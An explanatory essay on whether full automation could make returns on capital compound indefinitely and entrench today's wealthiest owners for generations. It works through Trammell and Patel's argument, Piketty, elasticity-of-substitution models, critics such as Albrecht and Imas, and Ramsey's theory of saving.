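# Compounding wealth after automation, and whether it could entrench a few owners for generations

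## What full automation would change about income from capital

Most income today is pay for work. If machines could produce everything that people now produce, nearly all income would go to the machines' owners, who could spend it on more machines without needing people to run them. A fortune could then grow for as long as its holders kept reinvesting. A few owners and their heirs, or trusts and foundations acting for them, might hold most of the world's wealth for generations while newcomers had no way to catch up. This state is known as entrenchment.

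The fullest recent statement of this idea is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which described a similar spiral as the normal course of history. Trammell and Patel think Piketty misread history, but that automation will probably make his theory true.

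### Capital and what it earns

Capital is everything productive other than human work: machines, buildings, software, land, and claims on the firms that own them, such as shares. The capital share is the part of a country's income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest, which pays people for their work. In rich countries the capital share has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

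For a single owner, the net return is the figure that matters. This is the yearly income from capital, minus the value lost to wear and obsolescence, as a percentage of the capital's value. A machine that costs $1,000, earns $150 in a year and loses $100 of its value in that time has a net return of 5 per cent.

The return on capital depends on how much capital there already is for each worker. Trammell and Patel give the example of a carpenter, who gains a lot from a first hammer and perhaps a little from a second, but almost nothing from a third, because the carpenter has only two hands. The carpenter's time is then scarcer relative to hammers, so it earns more. So when capital grows faster than the number of workers, returns tend to fall and wages tend to rise.

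An owner who saves more still gets richer. But each extra machine slightly lowers what everyone else's machines can earn, and if the return drops fast enough, the owners as a group end up with less. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert. An owner who digs another well earns more, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses, their combined income falls, and the people who drink the water benefit.

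### Gross substitutes and gross complements

How fast the return on capital falls is an empirical question, which economists summarise with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. This number measures how strongly firms shift towards machines when labour becomes relatively more expensive. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) gives an example in which wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms use 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour, so the elasticity is 2.

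The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, also determines how accumulating capital changes the division of income between them. If K is capital, L is labour, r is what a unit of capital earns (before wear) and w is the wage, then capital income divided by labour income is (r/w) × (K/L). When K/L rises by 1 per cent, r/w falls by about 1/σ per cent. If σ is constant, the ratio of the two incomes is therefore proportional to (K/L) raised to the power 1 − 1/σ.

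Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above 1, lowers it if σ is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if σ is exactly 1. Capital and labour are gross substitutes in the first case and gross complements in the second.

If capital owners start with a third of all income and capital per worker doubles, their share falls to 20 per cent when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, and rises to about 41 per cent when it is 2. After ten doublings, their share is about 0.05 per cent with the lower elasticity and 94 per cent with the higher one.

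Wages rise in both of these economies. Gross substitution concerns how income is divided between labor and capital, and workers can earn more even as their share of the total shrinks. Much of the popular argument about automation and poverty confuses a falling labor share with falling wages.

### Piketty's argument and why most economists rejected it as history

Piketty started from the observations, which few people dispute, that the rich save a larger fraction of their income than the poor and that they earn higher returns, partly because they can pay for better managers and make investments that aren't open to small savers. Their capital therefore grows faster than other people's. Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality widens from generation to generation until a dissipation shock, such as a war or a spendthrift heir, breaks up the fortunes.

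Concentrated ownership of capital does not by itself make incomes ever more unequal. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, as Trammell and Patel point out, but this barely affects the distribution of income because carrots account for so little of it. Capital accounts for much more, but if its share stayed at a third, even one person who owned all the country's capital would receive only a third of national income. For income inequality to keep growing, the capital share has to rise as the rich accumulate. Piketty argued that it does, and that capital and labour have been gross substitutes for centuries.

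Most economists disagreed with the book on this point, partly because capital's share of income has long been fairly stable. Keynes remarked on that stability in 1939, and Piketty's account implies it was an accident. If production needs both capital and labor, much as walking needs both left and right shoes, spending on the two should stay roughly in step. A steady share doesn't settle the matter on its own, though, since an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 would also produce it.

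The direct estimates are stronger evidence. Studies of firms and industries find that the value of extra capital falls quickly as capital accumulates. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel also cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, a result that is robust for the United States. Albrecht disagrees with Trammell and Patel on much else, but he reads the evidence the same way and puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1.

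Indirect evidence also suggests that capital cannot yet easily replace labour. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, as one would expect if labour were the bottleneck. If robots and workers were interchangeable, someone with a hundred workers and a thousand robots would gain ten times as much from a 1 per cent improvement in the robots as from the same improvement in the workers, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots. Capital that could replace labour could also sustain growth by itself, and each technical advance would permanently raise the growth rate. The leading economies have instead grown at a roughly steady pace for a very long time.

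According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty's case for the opposite view rested on a single episode. In the middle of the 20th century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were gross complements, scarce capital should have earned a larger share of income, and instead its share dipped. But both countries regulated capital unusually tightly then. War had also destroyed a lot of equipment, so for a time owners could rebuild without running out of workers to use the new equipment. In 2014 the economist Matthew Rognlie argued that the anomaly disappears under better accounting. Rognlie subtracted depreciation, corrected for changes in the price of capital goods and left out housing, which provides its service without labour and so has no reason to complement it. With these changes, the two countries' capital stock and capital share moved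 in opposite directions, as gross complementarity predicts.

All these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people.

### What automation would remove

Trammell and Patel accept the critics' account of the past but draw the opposite conclusion about a fully automated economy. If accumulation by the rich corrected itself because there were too few workers to run the machines, the correction stops once machines no longer need workers. They define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and the machines are plentiful. Robots can then build, run and repair other robots, so they stay useful as they multiply, and capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent.

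Some jobs, such as a singer's or a footballer's, may be human by nature, and Trammell and Patel do not deny it. Their definition of full automation requires only that buyers find the machine-made alternative close enough that they do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine-made one gets cheaper. If they did, the labour share could hold steady or even rise, however good the robots were. Economists call this the Baumol effect, the tendency of spending to drift towards whatever is hardest to produce more efficiently. Trammell and Patel offer no direct evidence about future tastes and argue mainly from how profitable it would be to automate the remaining work.

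Two other equalising forces would weaken along with the hammer effect. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had underused workers and could import the equipment to make them productive. Once production no longer depends on labour, Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per head to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. New firms also create fortunes for founders and early employees, so the biggest gains don't all go to people who were already rich. This would stop if the entrepreneurs were machines that people could own and bequeath.

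The conclusion is stark: "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest when the transition occurs", or to their heirs. Within that group the winners would be the owners who save most and invest for long-run growth. The conditions behind this forecast lie scattered through the essay, and it needs all of them:

- Full automation arrives, and capital and labour become gross substitutes.
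- The net return stays high enough for capital to keep growing without more workers.
- Some owners persistently have a higher saving rate (the fraction of income that they reinvest) or earn higher returns than others.
- Dissipation shocks become rare, whether because politics is more stable, because owners stop dying, or because they adopt commitment devices, legal or technical arrangements that prevent later holders from spending the wealth or giving it away.
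- The rich do not become far more generous than they have ever been.
- Governments do not agree on a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital.

Full automation would make incomes very unequal even if everyone saved at the same rate. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini would settle at about 0.95 under full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. Differences in saving and returns would push it higher.

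### Who owns capital now

That high plateau comes from how ownership is distributed at the start, because once pay fades out, income is distributed the way capital is. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, citing a UBS report that is no longer online.

The newest detailed figures come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, conducts every three years. It released the 2025 results in October 2026. The wealthiest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half held 2 per cent, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr that appears in The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* (2026). If wealth were spread equally within the top tenth,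 the bottom half and the group between them, those shares would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. Wealth is unequal within these groups, so the true figure for households must be higher.

The survey also suggests that income inequality narrowed slightly while wealth inequality grew. The median family's income rose 7 per cent after inflation while the mean fell 6 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). The median net worth of the poorest quarter of families dropped from $3,800 to $1,700, while that of the top tenth rose from about $4.15 million to about $4.94 million, according to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*. A separate Federal Reserve series, reported by CBS News, put the top 1 per cent's share of all wealth at 31.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the highest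 since the series began in 1989.

Total net worth may still be the wrong measure, because automation would not raise the value of all capital equally. About half of what the poorest half of Americans own is real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Firms would gain far more, and their ownership is much more concentrated. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of households owned 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent. In early 2026 the bottom half held 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini of at least about 0.9 for listed shares, and expect private companies, which account for much of the new AI wealth, to have even fewer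 owners. This concentration makes their rough guess of 0.95 reasonable.

### How far automation has gone

Full automation has not happened. Workers still receive more than half of what American businesses produce, though less than they used to. In the third quarter of 2026 pay came to 53.0 per cent of output in the nonfarm business sector, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* had an even lower number for the spring, which the bureau must since have revised upwards.)

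The other 47 per cent overstates what owners can reinvest, because it includes some taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Trammell and Patel note that the capital share for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. A falling labour share also does not show that machines are replacing people wholesale. Barr named technological change, market concentration and workers' declining bargaining power as causes of the long decline in labour's share, and said of AI in November 2026 that "its implementation is still limited so far".

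Trammell and Patel do not predict when full automation will come, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers gave a median date just after 2100 for machines able to do all human work, and a one-in-four chance by 2058. AI has advanced a lot since the survey.

Gross substitutability between capital and labour would also not be enough to drive labour's share of income to zero. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share over some range, but that share could rise from 30 to 70 per cent and stop there. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines could perfectly replace people in every task, or if capital kept growing without limit relative to the workforce. Capital will grow that way only if its net return never falls below the return savers require to postpone consumption.

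## Whether returns would stay high as capital piles up

How far the return falls depends on how machines and people combine to produce things. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of capital and labour into output. The usual one for this question keeps the elasticity of substitution σ constant:

Y = A × (a × K^θ + (1 − a) × L^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = 1 − 1/σ

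Y is yearly output, K is capital and L is labour. A measures general productivity, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight in production. K covers only the capital that people can make more of, such as machines and buildings, and leaves out land and minerals until later.

The marginal product of capital is the extra yearly output from one more unit of it. Under competition this is roughly what the unit earns for its owner before depreciation. In this formula it equals

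A × a × (a + (1 − a) × (L/K)^θ)^(1/θ − 1)

If capital piles up while the number of workers stays the same, L/K shrinks towards zero. When σ is above 1, θ is positive, so the term containing L/K shrinks towards zero too, and the marginal product falls towards a floor of A × a^(σ/(σ−1)). When σ is 1 or less, there is no floor, and the return falls towards zero.

Suppose output follows a CES production function with productivity A = 1, a weight on capital of a = 0.5, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of σ = 2. An extra unit of capital then earns 50 per cent a year when there is one unit per worker, and 27.5 per cent when there are a hundred. However much capital accumulates, the return stays above 25 per cent.

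Owners will keep adding capital as long as it earns enough to cover depreciation and the return they require for delaying consumption. If depreciation is 10 per cent a year and they require 4 per cent, capital must earn at least 14 per cent. In this example it never earns less than 25 per cent, so accumulation never stops. If depreciation is 30 per cent, capital must earn at least 34 per cent, and accumulation stops at about 7.7 units of capital per worker.

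In the economy with 10 per cent depreciation, capital can reproduce itself. Once labour's contribution is negligible, each unit of capital produces a quarter of a unit of output a year, while a tenth of the unit depreciates. If owners reinvested all the output, the capital stock would grow by 15 per cent a year and double in about five years, without new workers or inventions. They would have to reinvest 40 per cent of output to keep the stock from shrinking.

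A σ slightly above 1 is not enough to keep returns high as capital piles up. The table varies only σ, with A = 1, a = 0.5 and a required return of 4 per cent throughout.

| σ | Floor under the return | Accumulation with 10% depreciation | Accumulation with 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6% | stops | stops |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | stops | stops |
| 2 | 25% | never stops | stops |
| 3 | 35.4% | never stops | never stops |
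| Perfect substitutes | 50% | never stops | never stops |

Whether accumulation stops also depends on the return savers require. With σ = 1.5 and 10 per cent depreciation, savers who require 4 per cent eventually stop accumulating, but those content with 2 per cent never would. Albrecht allows that people may become more patient as they get richer, which would lower the return they require.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

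The example shows that a higher capital share, a capital share near 100 per cent and endlessly compounding wealth need not occur together, though people often treat them as one prediction when arguing about automation.

In the economy with 30 per cent depreciation, capital's share of output rises from 50 per cent, when there is one unit of capital per worker, to 74 per cent. It stays there because accumulation stops, so owners' wealth no longer grows. Owners spend most of that 74 per cent on replacing machines. After replacement costs, they receive only about a quarter of the economy's remaining income.

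The capital share approaches 100 per cent only as capital per worker grows without limit. In the economy with 10 per cent depreciation, the share is 91 per cent at a hundred units of capital per worker and 99 per cent at ten thousand.

Wealth can also compound for a very long time without any rise in the capital share. That is roughly what has happened in rich countries so far, because better technology kept making workers more productive and gave them a use for more machines. Trammell and Patel forecast a more unusual case, in which wealth compounds by itself while labour's share falls to zero.

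### Albrecht's objection

Albrecht objected in January 2026 that Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution of capital for labour to a labour share of zero, skipping the case in which capital's share rises and then settles. Labour's share falls to zero only if the return on capital stays above the hurdle needed for further accumulation at every level of capital. If the return falls below that hurdle, even at a very large capital stock, accumulation stops there.

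He also argues that fast progress raises the return capital must earn for owners to keep accumulating it. A computer chip might lose 5 per cent of its value a year to physical decay, but if next year's chip is much better, obsolescence could take another 20 to 30 per cent. With 30 per cent depreciation and savers who require 3 per cent, capital would have to earn more than 33 per cent a year for ever. The progress that lets machines replace workers would also make it harder for owners to profit from accumulating machines.

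Albrecht writes that Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, reached basically the same conclusion in his own piece, that a labour share of zero is a knife-edge case.

"Knife-edge" is too strong a word for the formula, because endless accumulation does not require any number to take one exact value. With σ = 2, a = 0.5 and a hurdle of 14 per cent, accumulation never stops for any A above 0.56. Perfect substitution is not a separate route to a zero labour share, although Albrecht treats it as one. If machines and people are perfectly interchangeable, the wage in the formula is constant, so labour's share vanishes only if capital keeps growing.

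The argument from obsolescence has a bigger gap. A machine becomes obsolete because a better or cheaper one has arrived, and the next investor can buy that one. Suppose a machine costs $1 today and an identical one will cost 80 cents in a year. The owner loses 20 cents to the falling price and about 8 cents to wear, and wants 4 cents for waiting, so the machine has to earn 32 cents in its first year. If it would earn only 25 cents, nobody will build it. But if the price keeps falling at the same rate, a machine built next year needs to earn about 26 cents, and one built the year after about 20 cents, so investors start building again after two years. Falling prices delay accumulation but don't end it, provided each extra machine still makes 25 cents' worth of something people want.

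Evidence on how fast AI hardware loses value is mixed. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips depreciate by 30 per cent a year. Yet Patel pointed out on his podcast that Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, despite the release of much better chips. Better AI models had made each hour of computing more valuable. The higher price may reflect a temporary shortage, but it shows that rapid progress doesn't always make old machines worthless.

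Albrecht's strongest point is that returns would have to stay high "forever". Nobody has data on economies with ten thousand times as much capital per worker, so this is hard to establish. The point weakens the case for a labour share of exactly zero, but it does much less to weaken the case for entrenchment, which requires high returns for only a few generations.

### Goods that people want from people

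All of this assumes that people will keep wanting what the extra machines make. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas argues that as machine-made things get cheap, people will spend more of their money on what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that are worth more because a human provided them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art. Imas recounts a similar argument by Krier in *Someday we will all be artists*. If customers want something because a person spent forty hours making it, a robot can't supply the same thing by making it faster.

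Imas and his colleague Graelin Mandel tested this by having people bid for art prints. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had been involved, and varied whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of the human-made print by 44 per cent and the AI print by 21 per cent. Imas concludes that buyers regard anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist.

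Other experiments give less support to the idea that people will pay extra for human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson had 654 people judge a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. Forty per cent of participants had said they would pay less for AI writing, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). In research described by Columbia Business School, people generally couldn't tell AI images from lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, even when they felt sure they could. Any premium on the human version then depends on buyers trusting the label, which is easier with a live singer or a nurse than with a print.

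A small premium could nonetheless have a large effect. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, illustrates this with a formula for how satisfied a person is with K units of machine-made goods and L units of human-made ones:

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose machine-made goods can add up to 10 points of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1. Each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, and only machine-made goods keep getting more plentiful. If each person has one unit of each kind, people spend about 9 per cent of their money on human-made goods. If machine-made goods increase to five units each while human-made goods stay at one, that share rises to 52 per cent. With ten units it reaches 99 per cent, because machine-made goods are then so plentiful that they are nearly worthless.

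Trammell doesn't think this will happen, because the formula assumes a fixed list of goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notices that people can have only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, and predicts that everyone will end up spending their money on singers. A thousand years later, the share spent on singers is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Advanced AI could invent new goods as well as make them, which would keep raising the satisfaction machines can provide.

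He makes the same point with fizzy drinks. Americans drink many times more of them than they did a century ago, and the Coca-Cola Company controls how much original Coke it sells. If 7Up had been the only other drink, Coke's share of spending on fizzy drinks should have risen. Instead it fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent, because other firms kept inventing new drinks.

Trammell adds that human services take up the customer's time. Most people wouldn't go back to riding slow, bumpy horses even if the rides were free, and once machine-made entertainment is good enough, they might not want to give up an evening of it for a human concert.

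History also supports Imas's argument. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now, because as food got cheaper, people did not eat much more of it and instead spent the savings on other things. He cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and less than a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households today spend disproportionately on things like restaurant meals and education. Imas claims only that labour's share will not fall to zero, not that it will hold steady.

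Trammell replied in the comments under Imas's essay that what the rich buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are that rich, because the goods on sale will have changed. Someone in medieval England with forty times the average income was about as rich as a modest earner today, but we can't learn from their shopping how that earner divides up a budget. The economist Joachim Hubmer's work on American spending fits both accounts. Richer households buy more labour-intensive things, yet labour's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because firms kept finding new uses for capital.

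The historical record supports Trammell's view on pure performance, such as singing. It can't show who is right about nursing or teaching, because patients and pupils have never been able to choose a machine instead. Even if Imas is right, the consequences for ownership may be slight. Trammell notes that if the labour share stayed below 5 per cent, or consisted almost entirely of a few stars' earnings, nearly everyone would be as dependent on capital as if the share were zero.

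### Ten thousand per cent, counted in robots

If machines can build machines without help, their numbers could grow extremely fast even when people spend most of their money on other things, such as ballet. On Patel's podcast, Trammell gave the example of a robot that can turn itself into a hundred robots within a year, a return of about 10,000 per cent when counted in robots. But an owner who wants to spend the proceeds has to sell the robots, and their price may have collapsed.

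Suppose an owner has one robot today, worth one ballet ticket, and has a hundred robots next year as a result of investing it. If each robot is then worth just over a hundredth of a ticket, the owner can afford 1.05 tickets. The return is 5 per cent measured in ballet tickets and almost 10,000 per cent measured in robots.

Most growth models assume that giving up one unit of consumption always buys one unit of capital, which rules out capital becoming cheaper relative to consumer goods. That was a reasonable approximation for a long time, but the relative price of capital goods has fallen considerably in recent decades. Computing is the clearest case. Patel roughly estimates that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, and he cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has nevertheless been falling. Trammell describes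 Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price, as the value of computation halving every 18 months.

Falling prices weaken the case that owners will be able to buy up everything, because a fortune in robots may not buy many beach houses or concert seats. But an owner who reinvested would still have a hundred times as many robots as one who kept a single robot, and that could matter a great deal if robots are useful for something other than selling.

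Prices would also hold up if someone kept wanting more machines for their own sake. Patel asked whether a few greedy industrialists would be enough, and Trammell said they would. A person who never tires of accumulating would save the most, end up with most of the wealth, and spend it on capital. Imas thinks such people are rare, since most of the rich eventually want to buy things and be admired, but he had no answer to the point that a handful might be enough. Trammell's suggested reasons for wanting unlimited capital include military competition, political or religious influence, longer life, and philanthropy aimed at creating as many happy minds as possible.

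### Land, energy and other resources

Robots need metal, energy and land. If the supply of these can't grow along with the number of robots, returns will fall even if nobody needs workers. Albrecht mentions land as one reason the return might not stay above the hurdle.

Scarcity of natural resources currently does little to hold down returns to capital. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 per cent, which is much less than in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering. In the United States, mining accounts for 1.2 per cent of output, about the same as arts, entertainment and recreation.

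By a rough calculation, capital could grow a great deal before falling returns stopped further accumulation. Suppose resources keep taking 5 per cent of income and machines do all the work, so that reproducible capital takes the other 95 per cent. Each doubling of the capital stock then cuts the return by about 3.4 per cent, for example from 25 per cent to 24.1 per cent. In the earlier example, savers stop accumulating only when the return falls to 14 per cent. Falling that far from 25 per cent takes almost 17 doublings, or about 100,000 times as much capital.

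Returns to capital would fall sooner if machines couldn't economise on energy or land as these became scarce, because the share of income going to natural resources would then rise. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 per cent eventually, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it could stay low for a long time.

Slower accumulation wouldn't necessarily spread wealth around. When land and minerals become the scarce inputs, their owners collect the income. Newcomers can't create more land, so whoever had bought the best sites with earlier profits would be much harder to compete with than a factory owner.

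### How to tell whether capital is reproducing itself

Economic growth might be a poor guide, because measured growth could look fairly ordinary for a while even as the economy changed beyond recognition. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell explained that measured growth gives most weight to the goods people spend most on. New goods start with a small share of spending, and old ones lose their share as they become nearly free, so most spending goes to goods that are still moderately hard to make.

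The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking for an approaching takeoff by looking at several figures together, including whether capital's share of income is rising. He found no sign of one, and the figures were still flat when Trammell updated them, though Trammell compares the method to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. American workers' share of business output has since reached a record low, but a falling labour share can have many causes and tends to be a late sign of takeoff.

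Other measurements would test the points in dispute. If machine prices fall faster than the number of machines grows, total spending on them shrinks, and people are running out of uses for them. Rents on old chips would show how quickly obsolescence reduces returns. Imas wants surveys asking how much people would pay to keep a human doing one part of a service, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis, when machines do the rest. He says economists have almost no such data.

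The most direct measure is what Trammell calls the network-adjusted capital share. This is the share of a product's price that ends up with owners of capital, including those throughout its supply chain. Say a café charges $5 for a coffee, pays $1 in wages, keeps $1 for its owners and spends $3 on beans, cups and electricity. If half of what its suppliers receive eventually goes to capital, the network-adjusted share is $2.50 out of $5, or 50 per cent. Economists can calculate this share for the whole economy using government tables of what each industry buys from every other industry.

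If the share for chips, robots and power equipment reached 100 per cent, those industries could keep running and expanding without people. The share for these industries would give an earlier warning than the capital share of the whole economy, because they would go on to automate the rest. Trammell found that the share for American semiconductors has stayed at about 50 per cent. But the detailed tables come out only every five years, and he suggests watching countries such as Japan, where many industries are already more automated.

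## How differences in saving, returns and risk become shares of all wealth

If machines can do all the work and the return on capital stays high, every owner who reinvests gets richer, but their shares of total wealth need not change. A fortune's annual growth rate is its return multiplied by its owner's saving rate. An owner who earns 10 per cent and reinvests half of it increases the fortune by 5 per cent, the same as an owner who earns 5 per cent and reinvests all of it. If this growth rate is the same for everyone, each owner's share of total wealth stays constant, however fast the economy grows.

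### When every fortune grows at the same rate

L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a frozen world of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the work people now get paid for. Rudolf observes that it has been surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Able people are scarce, rich investors struggle to recognise them, and the best often care more about their own projects than about pay. AI workers would remove these difficulties, because anyone who could afford the computing could run copies of the best system and set them to any task. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. People with ideas but no money would then lose their main way of overtaking those who already have money.

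Large companies now also lose to start-ups because they can be slow or reluctant to undercut their own products, and buying copies of a brilliant engineer would not fix that. Start-ups might therefore keep beating large companies under full automation, but they would belong to whoever funded them.

Scott Alexander restates Rudolf's argument in terms of returns in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If AI gives everyone roughly equally good investment advice, everyone earns the same return, and the fortunes people held before automation all grow at the same rate.

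Alexander doubts that things would turn out so simply, partly because of how people might use a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. He imagines investments growing a thousandfold a year in the first few years and everyone receiving $50,000 a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million by the start of the second year. A neighbour who spent it all has only the next $50,000, and a billionaire who invested everything has $1 trillion.

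The billionaire had 40,000 times as much invested as the thrifty person at the start of the year and still does at the end. But the thrifty person is now 500 times richer than the neighbour. Anyone who starts a year later with the same $25,000 will have a thousandth as much as the thrifty person. Alexander suggests that the widest gap might eventually be between generations, because people alive at the transition would have had centuries to invest by the time others were born.

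Thousandfold returns could not last, but investing early would matter even at much lower rates. At 30 per cent a year, with all income reinvested, a sum invested 20 years ago is worth 190 times as much as the same sum invested today. At 5 per cent, it is worth less than three times as much.

### How a small difference compounds

Shares stay frozen only while every fortune keeps growing at the same rate. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to work with an owner's odds, meaning the owner's share of all wealth divided by everyone else's share. An owner with 1 per cent of the world's wealth has odds of 1 to 99, and an owner with half has odds of 1 to 1. The growth gap is the number of percentage points a year by which the owner's wealth outgrows everyone else's. (For a small owner, everyone else's wealth is practically the total.) If the gap stays constant, then

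odds after t years = starting odds × e^(growth gap × t)

where the gap is a fraction, so that 2 points is 0.02.

Suppose an owner with 1 per cent of all wealth saves 90 per cent of income, everyone else saves 50 per cent, and all earn a 5 per cent return. The owner's wealth grows by 4.5 per cent a year and everyone else's by 2.5 per cent. To reach half of all wealth, the owner needs the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's to rise 99-fold, which takes about 230 years. Getting from half to 90 per cent takes about another 110 years.

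If the return is 30 per cent and the saving rates are the same, the fortunes grow by 27 and 15 per cent a year. The gap is now 12 points, and the owner holds half of all wealth after about 38 years. An owner who starts with a tenth as much, 0.1 per cent of the total, needs about 58 years, only about 20 years longer.

Wages slow this process today, because most people save mainly out of their pay. In an economy where wealth is worth five years' income and earns 5 per cent, owners receive a quarter of all income and workers the rest. If ordinary people save a tenth of everything they receive, their wealth grows by about 2 per cent a year. Without wages it would grow by only 0.5 per cent. The wealth of an owner who reinvests 90 per cent of the return grows by 4.5 per cent a year, so the loss of wages would widen the gap in growth rates from 2.5 percentage points to 4, even if saving rates and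 the return stayed the same.

With more than two kinds of owner, the outcome depends increasingly on those who save the most, however little they own at first. In the table, everyone earns 5 per cent, and the groups differ only in how much they reinvest.

| Saving rate | Share at the start | After 200 years | After 400 years | After 600 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 12% | 52% | 89% |
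| 70% | 49% | 78% | 47% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 1% | almost nothing |

People who save 70 per cent appear to be ahead for two centuries, but then they fall behind. With a return of 30 per cent and the same saving rates, the shares in each column are reached six times sooner, so the last column shows the shares after 100 years.

### Patience, and a conjecture from 1928

Economists usually explain differences in saving by differences in patience. They measure patience with a discount rate, the percentage by which a person values satisfaction less for each year of waiting. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) gives an example in which satisfaction today counts for twice as much as the same satisfaction a hundred years later, which implies a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, the later satisfaction would count for only a twentieth as much as today's.

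Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, worked out how such people would behave. If the return on saving is higher than their discount rate, they save and let their spending rise over time. If the return is lower, they spend more now and less later, using up their capital and going into debt.

Ramsey then imagined a country of families that live for ever, each with its own fixed discount rate. The amount of labour is constant, so the return falls as capital builds up. He also assumed that some finite income gives a family all the satisfaction it can conceive of, which he called bliss, and that nobody can survive below some minimum. The economy settles only when no family wants to change its spending. Patient families, whose discount rates are below the return, must therefore have reached bliss, or they would still be saving. Families with discount rates above the return must have fallen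 to the minimum, or they would still be running down their wealth. Society divides into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Ramsey argued for this briefly at the end of his article, and Becker (1980) proved a version of it in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In Becker's model, firms compete, each household has a constant discount rate, and households can't borrow against their future wages. The only steady state is one in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. If three households have discount rates of 3, 4 and 5 per cent, the first keeps saving until the return on capital falls to 3 per cent, which is too low for the other two to hold any wealth.

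An economy doesn't necessarily reach a steady state, even if one exists. In 1987 Becker and Foias showed that the less patient households in this model don't always run out of capital within a finite time. A later proof confirmed that the most patient households do end up with everything in a version of the model where time is continuous, as in Ramsey's article.

Both results depend on families behaving as though they would live for ever, staying patient from one generation to the next. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs and so spend everything before they die. Each generation then starts work with no capital. The more patient people own more in middle age, but nobody's wealth compounds across generations.

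Ramsey and Becker also assumed that capital needs labour, so accumulation eventually stops. Under full automation, the return on capital might never fall as low as the most patient family's discount rate, and that family's wealth would then keep growing. Less patient families might also grow richer, but more slowly.

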